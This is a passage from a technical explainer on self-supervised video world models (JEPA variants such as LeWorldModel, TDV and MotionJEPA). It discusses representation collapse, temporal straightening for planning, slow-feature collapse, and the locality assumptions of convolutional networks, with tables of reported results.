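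Researchers have several protections against collapse. DINO-WM, an earlier world model, avoids the problem by freezing an encoder that has already learned from images, but that encoder can't adapt to the task. Other methods use a stop-gradient, which treats the target z_{t+1} as a fixed number when working out how to change the weights. The encoder then can't reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. Often the target comes from a teacher, a copy of the encoder whose weights θ̄ slowly follow the trained weights θ:

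θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ

When τ is 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each update. This usually works, but a constant representation would still give zero prediction error. Maes and colleagues also note that the procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective.

Variance and covariance penalties discourage collapse, much like the constraints in slow feature analysis. The world model PLDM combines them with other terms in a seven-term loss, and someone has to choose the six weights that balance the terms. Another option is inverse dynamics, which trains a small network to infer the action from two successive representations, a task that is impossible if the two are always the same.

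LeWorldModel adds only one term to the prediction loss. This term projects a batch of representations onto 1,024 random directions and penalises each projection for departing from a standard Gaussian. It discourages collapse because a collapsed encoder would produce a single spike in every direction. If the projections onto all directions are standard Gaussians, the full distribution must be an isotropic Gaussian, which is the condition in the LeJEPA identifiability theorem. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours.

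### Adding encoded motion to a frame

Daithankar, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions*, use prediction to train an encoder for still images. In their method, Temporal Difference in Vision (TDV), a frame encoder turns the current frame x_t into z_t. A motion encoder receives the pixel difference between the current and next frames, together with z_t, and outputs a change in representation, Δz_t. The prediction is their sum:

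ẑ_{t+1} = z_t + Δz_t

If the ball moves from pixel 100 to pixel 110, the frame representation can include its position, because the motion encoder can supply the 10-pixel shift. A loss that required the two frames' representations to match would push the frame encoder to discard the position.

The target is the true next frame as encoded by a slowly updated teacher network. TDV penalises the squared error between the prediction and this target. It also adds a loss from DINO, an image-training method that normally matches differently cropped and recoloured copies of a picture. This second loss compares how strongly the prediction and the target match a large set of learned prototypes, and it helps prevent collapse.

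Daithankar and colleagues compared TDV with DINO and iBOT, which adds masking. They trained all three on about 220,000 short clips of hands handling objects, froze the encoders, and trained another network to label each pixel of a photograph by category. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories, out of 100. ADE20K contains varied indoor and outdoor scenes, and Cityscapes contains street scenes.

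| Test and encoder size | TDV | DINO | iBOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, small | 10.54 | 10.71 | 10.60 |
| ADE20K, larger | 9.57 | 10.48 | 9.94 |
| Cityscapes, small | 37.54 | 39.85 | 39.34 |
| Cityscapes, larger | 36.21 | 39.97 | 38.94 |

With the small encoder, TDV almost equals the others on ADE20K, but all three scores are very low. With the larger encoder it is 0.9 points behind DINO, and on Cityscapes it is 2.3 and 3.8 points behind. TDV also did worse on both tests with the larger encoder, which is discouraging for a method whose main appeal is that it should scale well.

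TDV did better on tests of motion. After further training on optical flow, the small TDV encoder had an average error of 9.8 pixels on the simpler version of an animated film, compared with 11.3 for iBOT and 13.0 for DINO. TDV was far worse at recognising what a picture shows. When the larger encoders classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours, TDV's top five choices included the correct category 17% of the time, compared with 41% for DINO.

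### Does prediction assume less than invariance?

Daithankar and colleagues argue that TDV relies only on the past causing the future. Training an encoder to represent an image the same way after recolouring assumes that colour doesn't matter, which is wrong for someone judging whether fruit is ripe. Predicting the next frame doesn't require the encoder to ignore anything in particular. In one test, removing the motion encoder, so that the representations of successive frames had to match, caused collapse. This supports their case for modelling change, although the contrastive networks trained on head-mounted video did learn useful features by matching nearby frames.

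I don't think their broader claim holds, because TDV doesn't actually predict the future from the past.

The motion encoder receives the difference between the current frame and the next one, and adding that difference to the current frame gives the next frame exactly. This would be true even in a slideshow of unrelated photographs, where earlier photographs don't help predict later ones. So causality can't explain why the target is predictable. The task is closer to translating a known change in pixels into a change in representation.

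TDV works best when the change between frames is simple, so it assumes a kind of coherence. When Daithankar and colleagues gave the motion encoder a full frame instead of the difference, the model collapsed. Training on a video collection with many cuts also worked less well, even after they split it into smaller chunks to avoid the cuts. This collection had twice as much video as the hand clips, but after the same number of training steps, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 10.8%, compared with 17.1% on the hand clips. It took three times as many steps to nearly catch up. Jerky head-mounted video made the differences too noisy for the motion encoder to learn from consistently.

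The prototype loss makes its own assumptions. The experiment cited as evidence that weaker assumptions work better with more data varied the masking of still images, not anything in TDV. It seems fairer to say that TDV assumes less about which differences between images are irrelevant and more about how video changes.

### Straight paths in human vision

A representation is especially easy to predict if it keeps moving in the same direction. Straightness is the cosine of the angle between successive steps:

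v_t = z_{t+1} − z_t

C = (v_t · v_{t+1}) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_{t+1}‖)

It is 1 if the path continues straight, 0 if it turns through a right angle and −1 if it reverses. Unlike steadiness, it doesn't depend on speed, so a step of 1 followed by a step of 5 in the same direction still scores 1.

Smooth motion in the world usually gives a crooked path in pixels. Suppose a white dot crosses a row of three pixels, giving the frames (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The steps between frames are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, so the path turns by 120 degrees. If the representation is the dot's position, the path is 1, 2, 3 and the cosine is 1, so the path is straight. A cross-fade, in which the dot fades out on the left while another fades in on the right, gives a straight path in pixels, though nothing in the scene moves that way.

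In *Perceptual straightening of natural videos* (2019), Olivier Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Eero Simoncelli proposed that human vision straightens natural sequences. They couldn't observe the representation directly, so they measured how well people could distinguish two frames from the same clip, and treated frames that were easier to distinguish as further apart in the brain's representation. These distances show how much the sequence's path through the representation bends. If frame 2 is one unit from both frame 1 and frame 3, the path is straight when frames 1 and 3 are 2 units apart, and turns through a right angle when they are about 1.41 units apart.

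Natural clips with very curved paths in pixels had much straighter perceptual paths. Artificial sequences that were straight in pixels became more curved, so the visual system doesn't straighten every sequence. Natural-looking sequences that were also straight in pixels ended up less curved than the artificial ones. In 2021, Hénaff and colleagues found a similar contrast between natural and artificial sequences in recordings from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques.

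These results fit the idea that vision makes the future easier to extrapolate, but they don't show that the brain learned to straighten paths by predicting. Models of early visual processing also straightened the natural clips, so filters that serve other purposes might produce the straightening.

### Straightening a world model

An agent with a world model can plan by imagining. It encodes its current view and a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to work out where a sequence of K actions would lead, and adjusts the actions to reduce the distance between the final representation z_K and the goal z_g:

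cost = ‖z_K − z_g‖²

That distance can be misleading. In a U-shaped maze, two points on either side of a wall look almost the same from above, but the agent has to go all the way round to get from one to the other. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, addressed this by adding a straightness term to JEPA training:

L = L_pred + λ(1 − C)

The encoder can then represent the route around the bend as something closer to a straight line. After training, the distance between two representations closely followed the minimum number of steps between the corresponding points in the maze, even though the training routes were far from the shortest. In a modified maze where touching the right wall sent the agent to the left side, the planner could use the shortcut, so the distances didn't just reflect how similar two views looked.

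Wang and colleagues tested planning with goals 25 steps away. The planner improved its actions by gradient descent, repeatedly changing them in the direction that reduced its objective function fastest, and then carried out the whole plan without taking new observations. One comparison used frozen DINOv2 features, and another compressed those features with a projector, a small trained network.

| Success (%) | Frozen features | With projector | Projector and straightening |
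|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with a door | 52.7 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| U-shaped maze | 35.3 | 44.0 | 94.0 |
| Larger maze | 40.8 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 56.0 | 70.0 | 77.3 |

Wang and colleagues highlight improvements of 20 to 60 points over the frozen features. The straightness term accounts for 50 points in the U-shaped maze but only 7 to 11 in the other tasks, where most of the gain came from training the projector. When the agent replanned as it went, straightening raised success in the U-shaped maze from 81% to 100%. On the block task, neither a slowness penalty nor a contrastive loss over time improved on the projector alone, so straightening does more than make features slow.

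The benefit also depends on the planner. The cross-entropy method tries many random action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. It takes about ten times as long as gradient descent here but is less likely to get stuck when the planning objective is badly shaped. With this planner, straightening improved results on three of the four tasks but lowered success in the larger maze from 92.7% to 86.7%. Block-pushing remained difficult with goals 50 steps away. Even with replanning, the model with a projector succeeded 27% of the time without straightening and 24% with it.

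### Why straighter paths can make planning easier

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for a simplified world in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action:

z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t

Let ε be the size of A − I, where I is the identity matrix. ε measures how much the state can drift in one step when the agent does nothing. If ε is zero, each action just adds its own change to the state.

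Gradient descent is slow when the cost forms a long, narrow valley, steep across and nearly flat along its length. The condition number κ is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, leaving out directions in which the cost doesn't change at all. Wang and colleagues prove that for a plan of K steps and ε below 1,

κ ≤ κ(B)² · ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(K−1))

If actions push the state equally easily in every direction, κ(B) is 1. For 25 steps the exponent is 48, so the limit is (1.01/0.99)⁴⁸, or about 2.6, when ε is 0.01, and about 122 when ε is 0.05. At the best fixed step size, each gradient descent update multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Reducing that part a hundredfold would take about 6 updates if κ is 2.6 and about 280 if κ is 122.

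This makes a small amount of drift look disastrous, but the formula gives only an upper limit, and a loose one. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter limit, which adds up the effects of the individual steps:

κ ≤ κ(B)² · Σ(1 + ε)^(2k) / Σ(1 − ε)^(2k), with k from 0 to K − 1

For the same two values of ε, this comes to 1.6 and 10.8. Wang and colleagues' models also predict five environment steps at a time, so K is only 5 for their 25-step plans. Even the looser formula then gives 2.2 when ε is 0.05 per model step.

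A straight path doesn't guarantee low drift, either. A ball rolling at constant velocity, represented by its position in pixels and its velocity in pixels per frame, follows a perfectly straight path, but its position changes at every step without any action. Here ε is 1, and the bound is uninformative. Wang and colleagues show that, under some conditions on speeds and actions, a high cosine keeps A close to I along the directions in which the state moves, which is weaker than the theorem requires. Their actual predictors are also nonlinear. The proof gives a plausible reason for the planning gains, but the experiments are better evidence of the size of those gains.

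### Models that straighten by themselves

Prediction can straighten a representation without a loss term that rewards straightness. Maes and colleagues found that the cosine between successive steps rose throughout training as LeWorldModel learned the block-pushing task. Its paths became straighter than those of PLDM, which has a loss term for smoothness over time, but that term penalises the size of each step and not its direction.

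Maes and colleagues suggest that the bell-curve penalty leaves the encoder free to straighten paths, because it applies to each time step separately and doesn't constrain how one leads to the next. They call this a form of "temporal collapse" but think it helps with planning. LeWorldModel succeeded on 96% of the block-pushing tests, compared with 78% for PLDM, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to straightness.

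Training on prediction alone doesn't always straighten the paths. Wang and colleagues usually saw some straightening, but one type of encoder trained from scratch developed extremely crooked paths in three of their four environments. In the two-room task, that encoder succeeded only 1% of the time, and adding the straightness term raised this to 85%.

Not every accurate representation should be straight. The LeJEPA theorem assumes latent variables that drift at random, with a correlation of ρ between successive values. The correlation between successive steps, which measures straightness, is then −(1 − ρ)/2, or about −0.05 when ρ is 0.9. A much straighter representation would misrepresent how the latent state changes. A robot also has to change direction when it picks up a cube and sets it down somewhere else.

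### When the straightest model plans worse

*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on such a task, using a simulated robot arm. The first was LeWorldModel, the second replaced the bell-curve penalty with inverse dynamics, and the third also learned to recover measured physical quantities, such as positions and velocities, from pairs of representations.

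| Model | Straightness | Planning success | Dimensions of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 74% | 17 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.62 | 85% | 30.2 |
| Inverse dynamics and physical state | 0.55 | 87% | 32.8 |

The last column gives the average number of directions, out of 192, needed to capture 95% of the squared movement along a path. LeWorldModel had the straightest paths and the lowest success, and its movement took about half as many directions to capture as that of the other models.

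An average cosine can hide this kind of restriction. If a representation can only move back and forth along a line, every cosine is either 1 or −1. When it reverses on about 15% of steps, the average is 0.69, although such a representation could hardly describe a robot arm. In the path that Liu and colleagues examined closely, LeWorldModel moved in nearly the same direction most of the time, with a few almost complete reversals.

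This comparison doesn't show that straightening made LeWorldModel plan badly. The best model had physical measurements to learn from, which the others lacked, and Liu and colleagues took LeWorldModel's success rate from its own paper instead of running the test themselves. Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, provide a cleaner test, because they added the straightness term to LeWorldModel and otherwise kept its training the same. They also tried a loss that compares the direction of movement with the direction of the action:

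L = average of [cos(Δz_t, Δz_s) − cos(a_t, a_s)]²

Here t and s are different times in the same short sequence. The representation's path should stay straight while the agent repeats the same action, and turn by a right angle if the action does. The table lists success rates with the cross-entropy method.

| Task | LeWorldModel | With straightening | With action matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 89.3% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
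| Robot arm and cube | 63.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Two rooms | 76.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Two-jointed arm | 83.3% | 81.3% | 80.7% |

Straightening raised success on the cube task by 10 points, even though Liu and colleagues found that the straightest model did worst on that task. Straightening can therefore help a given model even if straightness isn't a good way to rank different models. It had no effect on success at block-pushing, where LeWorldModel's paths were already fairly straight. A typical evaluation of these models uses 50 test problems, so differences of two or three points don't mean much.

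Action matching outperformed plain straightening in 16 of Fu and Ning's 20 combinations of task and planner and tied in two. This makes sense if the path should bend when the agent changes course. The advantage of action matching was less consistent for the two-jointed arm, where the same action moves the fingertip in different directions depending on how the arm is bent. Fu and Ning found that the action alone explained none of the variation in the fingertip's movement, while the action and the arm's current state together explained 98%.

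## When the easiest thing to predict is the wrong thing to learn

Suppose a JEPA trains on clips of robot arms, each filmed in a different kitchen. Its encoder could record the arm's position, which changes from frame to frame, or the colour of the wall tiles, which doesn't. The tile colour is a nuisance (variation irrelevant to the task), but encoding it satisfies both parts of the training objective. The colour is the same in the next frame, so the prediction error is zero, and it differs between clips, so the representations vary enough to avoid the penalty for collapse.

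Suppose one number in the representation must have a variance of 1. If it encodes the arm's position, and the best prediction has a correlation of 0.95 with the true value, the average squared error is 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1. If it encodes the background tiles, the error is 0, so training favours encoding the tiles. A larger representation may not help, because a detailed background can take up many numbers.

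### A dot on a noisy background

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) demonstrated the problem with videos of a dot moving around a square. The models trained on a million 17-frame sequences and also received the dot's displacement at each step as an action. The background was either random noise or a photograph, and it either changed in every frame or stayed fixed within a clip but differed between clips. The test was whether a linear probe could read the dot's position from the representation.

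The JEPAs located the dot well when the background noise changed unpredictably. When the background was fixed, they failed to locate it, even after the team tuned the settings for each type and level of noise. A model trained to reconstruct pixels located the dot against both backgrounds, as long as the noise was no more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Replacing the noise with a single stationary dot also made the JEPAs worse at locating the moving one.

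Sobal and colleagues showed theoretically that an encoder can reach zero loss by copying noise values from the image. These values don't change within a clip, so the prediction error is zero. They vary enough between clips to satisfy the variance penalty, and they are independent of one another, so the covariance penalty is also zero. The researchers worried that a model trained on dashboard-camera video might similarly encode the clouds rather than the traffic.

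### Comparing frames within a clip

A background can cause trouble without being completely fixed. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) varied how long the noise lasted as well as how strong it was. The noise at each pixel followed the same kind of rule as the latent variables in the LeJEPA theorem, with a correlation of α between successive frames. The noise is new in every frame when α is 0 and never changes when α is 1. In between, it lasts roughly τ = −1/ln α frames, or about 16 when α is 0.94.

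They tested one model on the moving dot and a quite different one on films of a real pendulum. Both models used a contrastive loss that compares each frame with many others at once. The matched pair is a frame's predicted and actual representations, and the unmatched representations are called negatives. Negatives usually come from other clips, but Gulati and Nemenman took theirs from other moments in the same clip.

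Suppose an encoder records only the background. Let the scaled similarity be 10 for identical representations and 0 for those of different backgrounds, with 16 negatives. If the negatives come from other clips, the loss is ln(1 + 16e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.0007. An encoder that recorded only the dot's position would probably do worse, because dots in different clips are sometimes in nearly the same place. If the negatives come from the same clip, they have the same background as the matched frame, so every similarity is 10 and the loss is ln 17, or 2.83, which is no better than guessing. To reduce it, the encoder has to record something that changes during the clip.

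With other-clip negatives, the probe's error under fixed noise rose towards that of random guessing as the noise got stronger, but with same-clip negatives it stayed close to the error of a network trained directly on the true positions. One version of the pendulum model represented each frame with only two numbers, so its results are easy to picture. Without noise, the frames formed a ring, and the pendulum's angle changed smoothly around it. Fixed noise broke the ring into separate clusters for different clips, and same-clip negatives restored it.

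Same-clip negatives worked worst when the noise stayed correlated for about the length of the clip. With α at 0.94, neighbouring frames have very similar noise, but the correlation between the first and last of 17 frames is only 0.37. The noise is therefore predictable and, like the dot, distinguishes early frames from late ones. This problem was small when the noise was weak, and it shrank as the clips got longer. Longer clips didn't help the usual method, whose worst error stayed near chance.

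The clips also need to show the right amount of motion. If the pendulum barely moves, the frames are hard to tell apart. If it swings for more than one full period, it returns to earlier states, and the loss pushes apart frames that show the same thing.

A more basic drawback is that same-clip negatives remove the incentive to record anything that stays constant, whether or not it is useful. An object's identity is constant within most clips, and it was the main thing that the networks trained on head-mounted video learned from slowness. A robot reaching for a cup doesn't need to know the colour of the wall but may need to know that the object is a cup, and the loss treats both the same way because both are constant.

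### The score without the ball

*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same failure in simple games. Its version of Pong has two bats, a fast ball and a scoreboard that rarely changes. Apart from velocities, the game's state can be described with six numbers. The representation has 192, which is more than enough to encode the whole state.

The table gives the error of a nonlinear probe, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The last column is the average error for a golf game with moving obstacles.

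| Model | Ball | Bats | Score | Golf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.776 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.763 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.760 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.727 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.061 |

In Pong, LeWorldModel with its default settings encoded the score but not the ball or the bats. The untrained network, with random weights, preserved a good deal of information about all three, so training had removed the information about the ball and bats. Tuning largely fixed this in Pong but made almost no difference in golf, where the model encoded the wooden background but not the ball.

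In a third game, where a dinosaur jumps over a cactus, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 in the first 5,000 training steps, then rose to 1 by step 20,000. The model had learned to represent the dinosaur and then stopped, even though its training loss looked healthy.

Inverse dynamics has the opposite bias. It trains the representation to reveal which action the agent took, so it kept the bats, which the agent controls, and lost everything else. MotionJEPA instead subtracts one frame from the next and encodes the difference image. A small network must predict this encoding from the representations of the two frames. A fixed background cancels out in the subtraction, while a moving ball appears in the difference image whether or not the agent controls it. MotionJEPA also keeps LeWorldModel's bell-curve penalty, which encourages it to record static features.

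The same problem affected planning. When Karmann and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds of four control tasks with wood grain that differed between clips, LeWorldModel succeeded on 20% of tests with goals 25 steps away. Inverse dynamics reached 77%, MotionJEPA 82% and the two combined 86%. On block-pushing, LeWorldModel succeeded on 4% of tests, compared with the 96% that Maes and colleagues had reported with a plain background.

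Slowness doesn't fully determine what a model represents. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a task in which a white ball bounces by itself and a red one moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to steer the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. After LeWorldModel was trained on this task, distances between its representations had a correlation of 0.40 with differences in the white ball's position and almost exactly zero with differences in the red ball's. The representations hadn't collapsed, but they left out the red ball, which the agent needed to control.

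### Single frames and velocity

Even a model that records the ball may not record its speed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frozen in a Frame* that these models predict the representation of a single frame. No encoder can recover velocity from one sharp frame.

If the predictor also receives only one frame, it has to average over the possible velocities, much as a pixel predictor averages possible futures into a blur. A single goal picture causes a related problem in planning, because it looks the same whether the cart stops at the goal or passes through it at speed.

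Zhang, Liu and colleagues probed the released versions of LeWorldModel on four tasks. The representations explained 94% to 98% of the variance in position but none of the variance in velocity, even when the probe received three successive frames. The argument about single frames doesn't explain the three-frame result, because subtracting one position from the next gives a velocity. Errors in the probe's position estimates might explain it. If a probe explains 95% of the variance in position, its typical error is 22% of the standard deviation in position. If the errors are independent, subtracting two such estimates raises the error to 32%. An object that moves much less than that between frames would seem to have no measurable velocity. Some of the tasks are also poor tests, because heavy damping or random forces make velocity matter little from one frame to the next.

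Their simulations of a sliding ball, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart are more informative. They started each system from the same position with two opposite velocities, then divided the gap between the model's two predicted paths by the gap between the true paths. The ideal ratio is 1.

| Model | Ball | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three frames | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.21 |
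| Position and motion | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

The last model, TI-JEPA, computes a separate motion code from the differences between recent frames' representations and also learns to predict this code. When the task was to stop at a goal, it finished 23% to 64% closer than the one-frame model. But the three-frame model did well on two of the three systems despite its single-frame target. LeWorldModel's predictor also receives three frames, so the lack of velocity information in its target does less harm than the comparison with the one-frame model suggests.

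### Slow-feature collapse

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, give a general account of the fixed-background problem. They divide a scene into a background that stays constant within each clip, a foreground that the agent controls, and distractors that move unpredictably whatever the agent does. Slow-feature collapse occurs when the representation depends only on the background. They measure how close a model is to it with

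χ = variance within clips / total variance

Ordinary collapse reduces the total variance to zero, but slow-feature collapse removes only the variance within clips, so χ is 0 even though the representations of different clips may vary widely.

LeWorldModel's bell-curve penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose an encoder ranks every kitchen by the colour of its tiles and converts the rank into the corresponding value on a bell curve, so the median kitchen gets 0 and one that ranks above 84% of the others gets 1. These values follow a bell curve exactly and never change within a clip, so the penalty and the prediction error are both zero. The same method gets around any penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of individual representations, including variance and covariance penalties. It fails if every clip has the same background, which helps explain why LeWorldModel works well on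 tasks with a fixed scene.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues also prove that the prediction error can be zero only if the current representation and the action together determine the next representation. The background meets this condition, but so does the position of an arm that follows its commands exactly. Slow-feature collapse is therefore an optimal solution, but it may not be the only one, and the theorem doesn't show which solution training will find.

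The collapse occurred in practice when the team trained models on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. Differences between clips accounted for 75% of the variance in the representation, compared with 28% in a simulated task with a nearly constant scene. In models trained without a remedy, swapping in the actions from another clip eventually made almost no difference to the predictions.

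Their remedy is inverse dynamics, which adds the loss

L = average of ‖I(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖² / d

where I is the network that guesses the action a, and d is the number of values in an action. Under slow-feature collapse, this network can do no better than guess an average action, so the loss is at least the variance of the actions. This is 1 if the actions have unit variance and the room gives no clue to them. With a weight of 50, collapse therefore adds 50 to the total loss, which makes it very expensive.

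The team scored each plan by comparing the planned path of the robot's hand with an expert's. A score of 100% is a perfect match, 0% is what an arm that never moved would get, and a negative score is worse than not moving. One set of models without inverse dynamics peaked at 8% during training and ended at −81%. With inverse dynamics, the score was 31%. The test used only 16 clips and no robot carried out the plans, but the difference is very large.

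Inverse dynamics needs a record of the actions, which most video lacks. The team also tried rewarding the representation for changing over time, which needs no such record. If a feature's average squared change is ϱ, and a fraction θ of that change is unpredictable, recording the feature alters the loss by

ϱ (θ − w)

where w is the weight of the reward. Training then prefers the feature to the background if θ is less than w. For noise that is new in every frame, θ is ½, because the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of either one. The features in the team's working model had a θ of 0.51, so any w high enough to include them would include the noise as well. None of the models trained this way planned clearly better than an arm that stayed still.

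Zhang, Terver and colleagues note that Sobal and colleagues' tests with three dots had already shown the opposite biases of prediction and inverse dynamics. The dots were in a square with sides of length 1, and guessing gave an error of 0.24. The JEPA's error was 0.07 for a stationary dot and 0.28 for the dot that the agent controlled. Inverse dynamics had an error of 0.27 for the stationary dot and 0.04 for the controlled one.

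### When slow features help

Discarding fast-changing detail can be useful if the slow features are the ones that matter. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels lost the position of the legs, which swing back and forth, but kept the robot's location. Planning the route at the higher levels and the steps at the lowest raised the success rate from 18% with one level to 73% with three. On tasks where everything changed at similar rates, the higher levels discarded little.

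Bui, Pippos and Dayoub (2026), in *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models*, found a similar benefit without retraining. In their simulations, a robot arm moves constantly, while the cube it has to put in a drawer moves only when the gripper carries it. In the full representation, a plan can seem close to the goal just because the arm ends in the right pose, even if the cube hasn't moved. They applied slow feature analysis to the representations of LeWorldModel and a version trained on three-dimensional points, and kept only the 42 slowest directions. This mostly preserved information about the objects and reduced information about the arm.

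Bui and colleagues then had a trained controller propose eight action sequences and chose the one whose predicted outcome was closest to the goal. Measuring distance with the slow features raised average success from 69.5% to 76.7%, while using all the features added only 1.3 points. This comparison used one training run per model. For a model with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, choosing actions with the slow features lowered success by 8.5 points. They also repeated the fixed-noise test and found that LeWorldModel still failed it, so the benefit depends on having no prominent background that varies between clips.

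### The traffic light and the cyclist

A different problem is that some features matter even though they can't be predicted at all. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) put a small patch in the corner of each image that determined which action would earn a reward. Its next value was a coin toss that the agent couldn't influence. A probe on a JEPA's representation read the patch correctly 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Increasing the representation from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised this only to 56%. Training the model on rewards as well fixed the problem, and accuracy was 77% even when rewards were recorded for only 2% of steps.

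Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that a JEPA can benefit from keeping a feature it can't predict if that feature helps predict others. They reject the concern that a JEPA for driving might drop traffic lights because it can't predict them, since that reasoning judges each feature separately. A light may change at random, but its current colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. An encoder that records the cyclist can therefore make better predictions if it records the light too.

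They prove that an ideally trained JEPA selects the set of features with the most predictive information, among the sets that fit its representation. Let X be the whole observation and Y the values of the features in the set. The best set is the one that minimises

H(Y_{t+1} | X_t) + I(X_t; Y_{t+1} | Y_t)

The first term is the uncertainty about the set's next values that would remain even if the predictor had the whole current observation. The second term, which Levy and colleagues call predictive leakage, is the information about those next values that the observation contains but the set leaves out. The two terms add up to the uncertainty about the set's next values given its current ones.

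Suppose the light is red or green at random at each step, and its current colour determines whether the cyclist rides or waits at the next step. The table compares pairs of one-bit features.

| Set | Uncertainty | Leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and traffic light | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclist and an unrelated flickering lamp | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two details of a fixed background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

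The light and the lamp are equally unpredictable, but the light is worth representing because it removes the leakage about the cyclist. Pendharkar's patch was more like the lamp, because it didn't help predict anything else in the image. The patch did determine the reward, but the training objective didn't include the reward.

The fixed background still has the lowest total. Replacing the traffic light with one background detail would also leave the first set's total at 1. In general, a completely random one-bit feature adds one bit of uncertainty and can remove at most one bit of leakage, so it can match a background detail but never beat it. The theory therefore explains how an unpredictable feature can survive, but it also supports Sobal and colleagues' point that a detailed fixed background can crowd out everything else. It also implies that whether a feature counts as slow depends on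 the time between frames, so a model might keep a feature at one frame rate and lose it at another.

Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of small photographs, using a representation of only three numbers so that the features had to compete for space. In the first test, one of two photographs changed at each step, and a randomly coloured light indicated which one would change next. The more reliable the light was, the more accurately a probe could read its colour from the representation, even though the light's next colour could not be predicted.

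In the second test, four photographs formed two pairs, and a photograph could reappear in its partner's position in the next frame. When the team made this more likely in one pair, the model represented that pair better and the other worse, though the other's behaviour hadn't changed. This is hard to explain if a model selects features only by how predictable they are. In the third test, they replaced one pair with a cycle of up to 16 photographs that were just as predictable on average. The larger the cycle, the less accurately the probe could identify its photographs, and at 16 the remaining pair was better represented. The photographs' size and layout also changed with their number, so capacity may not be the only reason.

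The theory suggests an indirect way to make a model keep a feature. When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one photograph, its partner became almost as easy to identify, even though the loss didn't include the partner. Each setting had only one training run. Giving the photograph directly to the predictor also strengthened the photograph's partner when copying between the two was fairly reliable. However, it had opposite effects on the two photographs in the other pair, which the theory doesn't explain.

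## Effects on network design, masking and the order of training data

Engineers also use coherence, or have to work around it, when they decide which pixels a network connects, how much of a video to hide during training, and what order to show the frames in.

### What convolution assumes

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 values. A layer that connects every input to every output and produces another image of the same size needs 50,176 × 50,176 weights, or about 2.5 billion, while a convolutional layer with a 3 by 3 filter needs nine.

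Two assumptions produce this saving. Locality means each output depends only on nearby pixels. This leaves nine weights per output and cuts the total to 451,584, by a factor of about 5,600. Weight sharing means every position uses the same nine weights, which cuts the total by a further factor of about 50,000. It assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting anywhere. Distant pixels can still affect the same output through several layers. Each 3 by 3 layer widens the area an output depends on by two pixels, so after ten layers it measures 21 by 21.

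A vision transformer assumes less. It usually cuts the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In an operation called attention, every token then collects information from all the others. The share that token i takes from token j is

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the two tokens. Distance doesn't appear in this formula. Information about position comes from a position embedding, a list of numbers added to each token according to its place in the image. If these embeddings start out random, the network has to learn from the training images which places are next to each other.

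Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, point out that the transformer retains some locality, because pixels in the same patch enter the network together while pixels in different patches interact only through attention. The transformer also keeps weight sharing by processing every patch with the same weights.

### Shuffling the pixels

Rearranging the pixels in images can test how much a network depends on locality. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) applied the same random rearrangement to every image in a collection. This loses no information, because the rearrangement can be undone. The table gives the percentage of test images that a convolutional network and a simpler, fully connected network each classified correctly.

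| Images | Convolutional, intact | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, intact | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Clothing | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Small colour photographs | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

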